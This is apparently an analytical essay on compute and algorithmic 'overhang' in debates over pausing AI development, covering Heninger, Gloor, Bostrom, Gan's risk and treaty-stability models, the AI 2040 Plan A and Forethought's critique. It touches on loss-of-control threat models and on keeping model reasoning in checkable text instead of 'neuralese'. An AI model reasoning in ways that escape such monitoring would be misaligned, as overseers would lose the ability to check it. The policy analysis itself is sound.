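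Developers may be able to use up an overhang quickly after a pause. If gw is right, OpenAI used up its training overhang in five or six months, although capability improved with much less of a speedup than pretraining loss did. It is also uncertain whether a pause would reduce demand for chips, since chip makers also sell to video gamers and to companies that run existing models, and a cap on the largest training runs would not restrict those customers.

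### The search for overhangs in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for historical cases of overhang, in which steady progress paused because of an outside cause, such as war or regulation, and then rapidly returned to the old trend. He found no good examples.

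The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not really resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the gap, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. From 1963, record speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the pre-war trend. Few people cared much about the record, so developers of a more important technology might have got the components they needed sooner.

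Progress in optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, since it paused and then returned fully to the trend. But it paused because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. These cases are closer to the original overhang argument, in which progress stalls until someone has a new idea, than to a government-ordered pause.

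Heninger also considered technologies that governments had restricted. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect costs to fall a millionfold, as they would have if the 1960s trend had continued to the present.

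Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom remove a restriction completely. For example, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) in 1974, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines the following year. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. AI is such a large part of the market for advanced chips that a pause would probably slow chip development too. He still considered an overhang plausible, but thought it more likely that AI progress would resume at a similar or slower rate.

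One reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may differ from most technologies, which are limited by research into the technology itself. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. If so, the record of other technologies is a poor guide to what would happen after a pause in AI.

The survey also contains fewer real tests of the argument than its several hundred graphs suggest. A technology tests the argument only if something external pauses its progress, the restriction is later lifted fully, and a key input keeps improving throughout. The land speed record roughly meets these conditions, and progress was faster after the pause. Readers proposed another case, the Washington naval treaty, which limited battleships until 1936. The US navy grew enormously afterwards, but Heninger found the tonnage figures too unreliable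 to use and thought international tension explained naval building better than an overhang did. That is reasonable, but an international pause on AI might end in a similar crisis, with governments spending as much as they could.

### Does racing now slow things down later?

Whether a pause would create an overhang depends on how much compute powerful AI needs. Lukas Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes the years when companies are still raising their training budgets from the years after they reach the most they are willing to pay. After that, training compute grows mainly as chips get cheaper. Spending the money early removes a source of sudden growth if powerful AI arrives only after budgets reach that limit, but mostly just brings powerful AI sooner if it arrives while budgets are still rising.

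Kaplan's figures favour Gloor's side, since they suggest that Anthropic could have trained much larger models in 2026 than most of those it released. Someone could still defend racing by accepting worse odds if powerful AI comes soon in return for better odds if it comes late. Gloor is sceptical, because slowing down too late can't be undone, while slowing down too early may turn out fine. But he admits that people might plausibly prefer a world in which somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years earlier. AI would now be more advanced in that world, but alignment researchers would have had all those years to study language models.

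Yudkowsky and Soares deny that gradual progress would make AI safe. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* points out that intelligence rose gradually from the level of chimpanzees to that of humans, and other animals still had no time to adapt. More basically, they object that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing each part, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. A steady supply of stronger models doesn't solve that problem. Belrose would answer that researchers need those models to work on it, and Gloor, who favours restrictions, agrees that language models made useful new experiments possible. The real disagreement is over how much the experiments help with much stronger systems, which arguments about surplus chips can't settle.

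Yudkowsky and Soares also call Altman's argument an excuse, because he went on to build far more computing hardware. By one critic's count, OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This expansion is a good reason to doubt how much the overhang worried him, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### When to pause

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists overhang among many ways a pause could backfire. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause explosive progress when it ends, before the world has had a chance to get used to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control them any longer. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of this is. One critic replied that he was describing a failed pause, since a successful one would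 also stop progress in compute and algorithms and last until there was a consensus on safety.

Considering only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that it is often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he endorses no particular policy. A short pause builds up less surplus compute than a long one. If available compute grows fourfold a year, it only doubles in six months.

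*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how the timing of a pause affects risk. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as people irreversibly losing control of AI. Compute grows fourfold a year, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a 12-month pause, a lab therefore has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast as when it stopped. If the pause comes at the start, the final system arrives at about month 23, roughly five months later than without a pause. This delay falls between the results of Stein-Perlman's two models, which would give a delay of twelve months or none.

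Gan divides the danger into state hazard, the risk per month of having a model of a given capability, and step hazard, the risk from each gain in capability. Call these *h* and *k*. If capability *F* rises at speed *v*, the risk per month is *h + kv*. Without any safety progress, the total hazard over the whole period is

∫ (*h/v*) *dF* + ∫ *k dF*.

Speed appears only in the first term, and moving faster makes that term smaller because the lab spends less time at each level.

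Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%. Waiting with a fairly safe model adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the lab then passes through the dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because the lab spends the year with a much more dangerous model. Bostrom's late pause could avoid this problem if safety research is far more productive by then, or if limiting the model's deployment keeps the danger low.

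Faster catch-up is harmless here because Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed instead quadrupled the step hazard per month, each step would be twice as dangerous even though it took half the time, and catching up quickly could make the pause harmful. Gan identifies this possibility as the overhang worry.

Safety research matters much more than catch-up speed in this scenario. If a lab pauses for a year from month 1.5 and moves its research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 20%, even though the lab then resumes with all its extra compute. But Gan derived the productivity of safety research from a guess about how much regulation would reduce the risk. That guess, the 75% and the 18 months are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing fourfold a year during the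 pause, which might not happen if governments restricted chips as well.

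## Should chips keep being built while AI development is restricted?

A government that wants to slow AI can restrict the software, the hardware or both. Spare compute accumulates if chip factories keep running while rules hold back research, and unused ideas accumulate if researchers keep working while the factories stop. In 2026, people who already agreed on a slowdown began to argue about which surplus is safer. In this dispute, "overhang" means the room a pause creates for much faster research if the rules fail.

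### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes Plan A, the course of action it recommends to governments. *AI 2040* forecasts that superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. In the scenario, the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Summaries give different dates for the pause because the plan has two kinds of restriction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* dates the pause in software progress from about 2030, while *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts the agreement in 2029 and the pause in 2035. The first restriction starts in about 2030, when the two countries begin holding back new methods, but models keep improving, mainly because compute grows. The second starts in 2035, when models are at about the level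 of top human experts and the countries also stop making them more capable until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the same order of events.

Plan A lets compute grow partly because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, and most of the chips are in very large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The plan doesn't try to keep methods secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make up a model. A secret project could copy a published method but would still need a data centre to use it.

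Spare compute can also make safer kinds of AI practical. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can check for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in internal numbers, known as "neuralese", might be more efficient but much harder to check. If reasoning in text needs ten times as much compute for the same result, a world with ten times as many chips can ban neuralese and still get the same results. One of the plan's authors calls this extra compute a "safety tax".

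Stopping everything for much longer would also be risky, because the agreement might not last. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. One of Plan A's authors estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. With a risk that high, the plan has to be judged largely by what would happen if it failed.

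### The "dry tinder" objection

Forethought compares Plan A, under which compute keeps growing, to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in all. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times (5^2) as fast as it would have in 2030, and if it broke down in 2040, about 625 times (5^4) as fast. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one.

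How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one later can't be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Forethought argues that Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

The figures also depend on an assumption about how much extra chips speed up research. Suppose an explosion would take one year with the compute of 2030, and research speed is proportional to compute to the power *a*. With *K* times the compute, the explosion would take 365/*K^a* days. The fivefold rule implies that *a* is about 0.7, compared with 0.5 in Gan's models and 0.25 in Yudkowsky's 2008 guess.

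| Speedup from extra compute | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold for each tenfold increase (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Square root (Gan) | 37 days | 4 days |
| 10-fold for a 10,000-fold increase (Yudkowsky) | 115 days | 37 days |

At 10,000 times the compute, the longest estimate is about 60 times the shortest. Nobody has measured the true exponent for research that AI systems do by themselves. Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for research compute is close to the square root's 0.5, but it holds the number of researchers fixed, and in an intelligence explosion extra chips also run extra AI researchers. In the same model, ten times the labour and ten times the compute together give ten times the speed, so the fivefold rule is not an extreme assumption.

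The 14-hour figure is still hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. An experiment that needs a week to give a result, for example, would still take a week with more chips. If such steps account for just a tenth of the original year, the explosion takes at least 36 days, even under the fivefold rule. That would still leave governments very little time, but it is a different problem from an explosion that finishes overnight.

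Plan A also creates a second surplus, of unused algorithms. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body called the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost at once. If they made its chips ten times as effective, the fivefold rule would cut the 15 days in the table to about three. This is close to the hardware overhang in "Hard Takeoff", except that the insight is already public and only a rule prevents its use.

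The plan predicts that compulsory publication will slow the search for such methods, since a company earns less from a discovery that its competitors can copy. But one co-author has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

### Would governments destroy the data centres?

A co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan wrote that the extra compute could easily make the world less safe than if no slowdown had happened. In response, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them permission to run. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy what the other had built, leaving both with smaller reserves, divided roughly as compute was before the deal.

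Forethought doubts that governments could act in time. Inspectors might need several days to confirm that a country was cheating, and its rival might need several more to respond. The table shows how much this worry depends on the returns to compute. A five-day delay would use up a third of a 15-day explosion but only about 4% of a 115-day one.

A bigger doubt is whether governments would act at all. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking, but here it would also stop them from punishing a country that broke the deal. If the United States broke it, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. China would also come out of the exchange relatively weaker. By 2040 in the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but China has only 8% of the compute in the reserves that survive, while the United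 States has 80%.

Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a country that kept its chip factories, and the robots that could build more of them, could soon replace what it had lost. To prevent a very fast explosion, the rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destruction on this scale.

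The plan would make destruction easier to carry out by placing the data centres close to the rival. Their owners couldn't defend them there, and could destroy them while withdrawing, without bombing them. But leaders would still have to choose to do it. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm, and a mistake could destroy most of the world's industry.

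### Stopping the chips first

Forethought prefers the reverse, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then let AI capability rise slowly through better software. Less spare compute would build up, so it would be less dangerous if the restrictions broke down, and countries would have less reason to fear that a rival would suddenly try to get ahead in AI.

This approach gives up some of the compute that could have been used for safer methods. To limit what secret projects could gain from leaked software, Forethought suggests favouring scale-dependent innovations and designing software to run badly on unapproved hardware. It isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but it leans towards starting with software because this is easier to reverse. Governments can build more chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy existing factories and data centres.

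I find this argument only half convincing.

Knowledge is even harder to remove than hardware, because governments can dismantle a chip factory, at great expense, but can't make researchers forget a published method.

A hardware freeze might not slow the discovery of new methods much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading language models and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed even under a limit of eight high-end chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the total gain would have survived a cap. But it does suggest that a hardware freeze would leave a growing surplus of ideas.

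Some of those ideas would have little effect until factories made more chips, which takes years, but others would make existing chips more productive immediately. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, three years of research on frozen hardware would raise effective compute 216-fold, more than the 100-fold growth in chips that Forethought fears by 2033. Freezing hardware therefore helps much less unless governments also slow the research.

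MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) is a draft agreement that would restrict both chip production and AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips to check compliance, and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe AI applications, but all work that advances the frontier of general AI would stop until it could proceed safely, which MIRI says could take decades.

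Under these rules, unused ideas and the potential for larger training runs should build up more slowly. But the agreement has to last much longer than Plan A. If half of all such agreements fail or degrade every ten years, only one in eight survives for thirty. This calculation applies one person's estimate well beyond the period it was made for, and an agreement that had lasted a decade might become sturdier. Still, it shows why the AI Futures Project wants to use the time quickly.

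One reader of *AI 2040* wanted to dismantle the chip industry, including the machines that make advanced chips. The reader thought that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 chips might be decisive if almost everyone else had given up their chips, whereas it would have little strategic weight in a world full of data centres. A large legal supply of compute therefore gives some protection against cheating, but it also makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous.

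### How long could an agreement hold?

Gan's November 2026 paper puts a number on the problem of chips accumulating during a pause. Two countries stop improving their models, and one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version, the follower's own research closes the gap at a rate *a* and copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. The catch-up time is then

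*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG/a*).

*G* stays the same during the pause, but compute doubles every six months, which raises *a* and lowers *T*. In the full model, catch-up takes 8.61 months if the follower starts cheating one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it starts two years in.

This leaves less time for the leader to detect the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating if the other doesn't respond in time. If inspections expose cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of exposure within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *m* reaches ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*. But inspections cost money, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing. At the assumed cost of 27 per unit of *m*, neither country will pay for an *m*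 above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only while the response time is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. Catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months of the pause, and voluntary cooperation is then no longer possible. Halving the cost of inspection extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

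The payoffs aren't based on data, so the exact dates mean little. Deterrence is also a weak standard. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely exposure is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The example also treats any overtaking as decisive. In the full model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first once it restarts.

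Plan A's five-year pause looks far too long by this standard, but compute grows more slowly in Plan A than Gan assumes. In Gan's example, compute rises about ninefold by month 18.9. The AI Futures Project has compute growing by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, a ninefold rise takes nearly five years. This rough conversion suggests that slower chip production could extend an agreement at least as much as cheaper inspections.

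Plan A would also make the two countries more equal, because research would be published and China would get a larger share of the world's compute. In Gan's model, greater equality shortens the time available to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, which is already below the limit on the first day of the pause.
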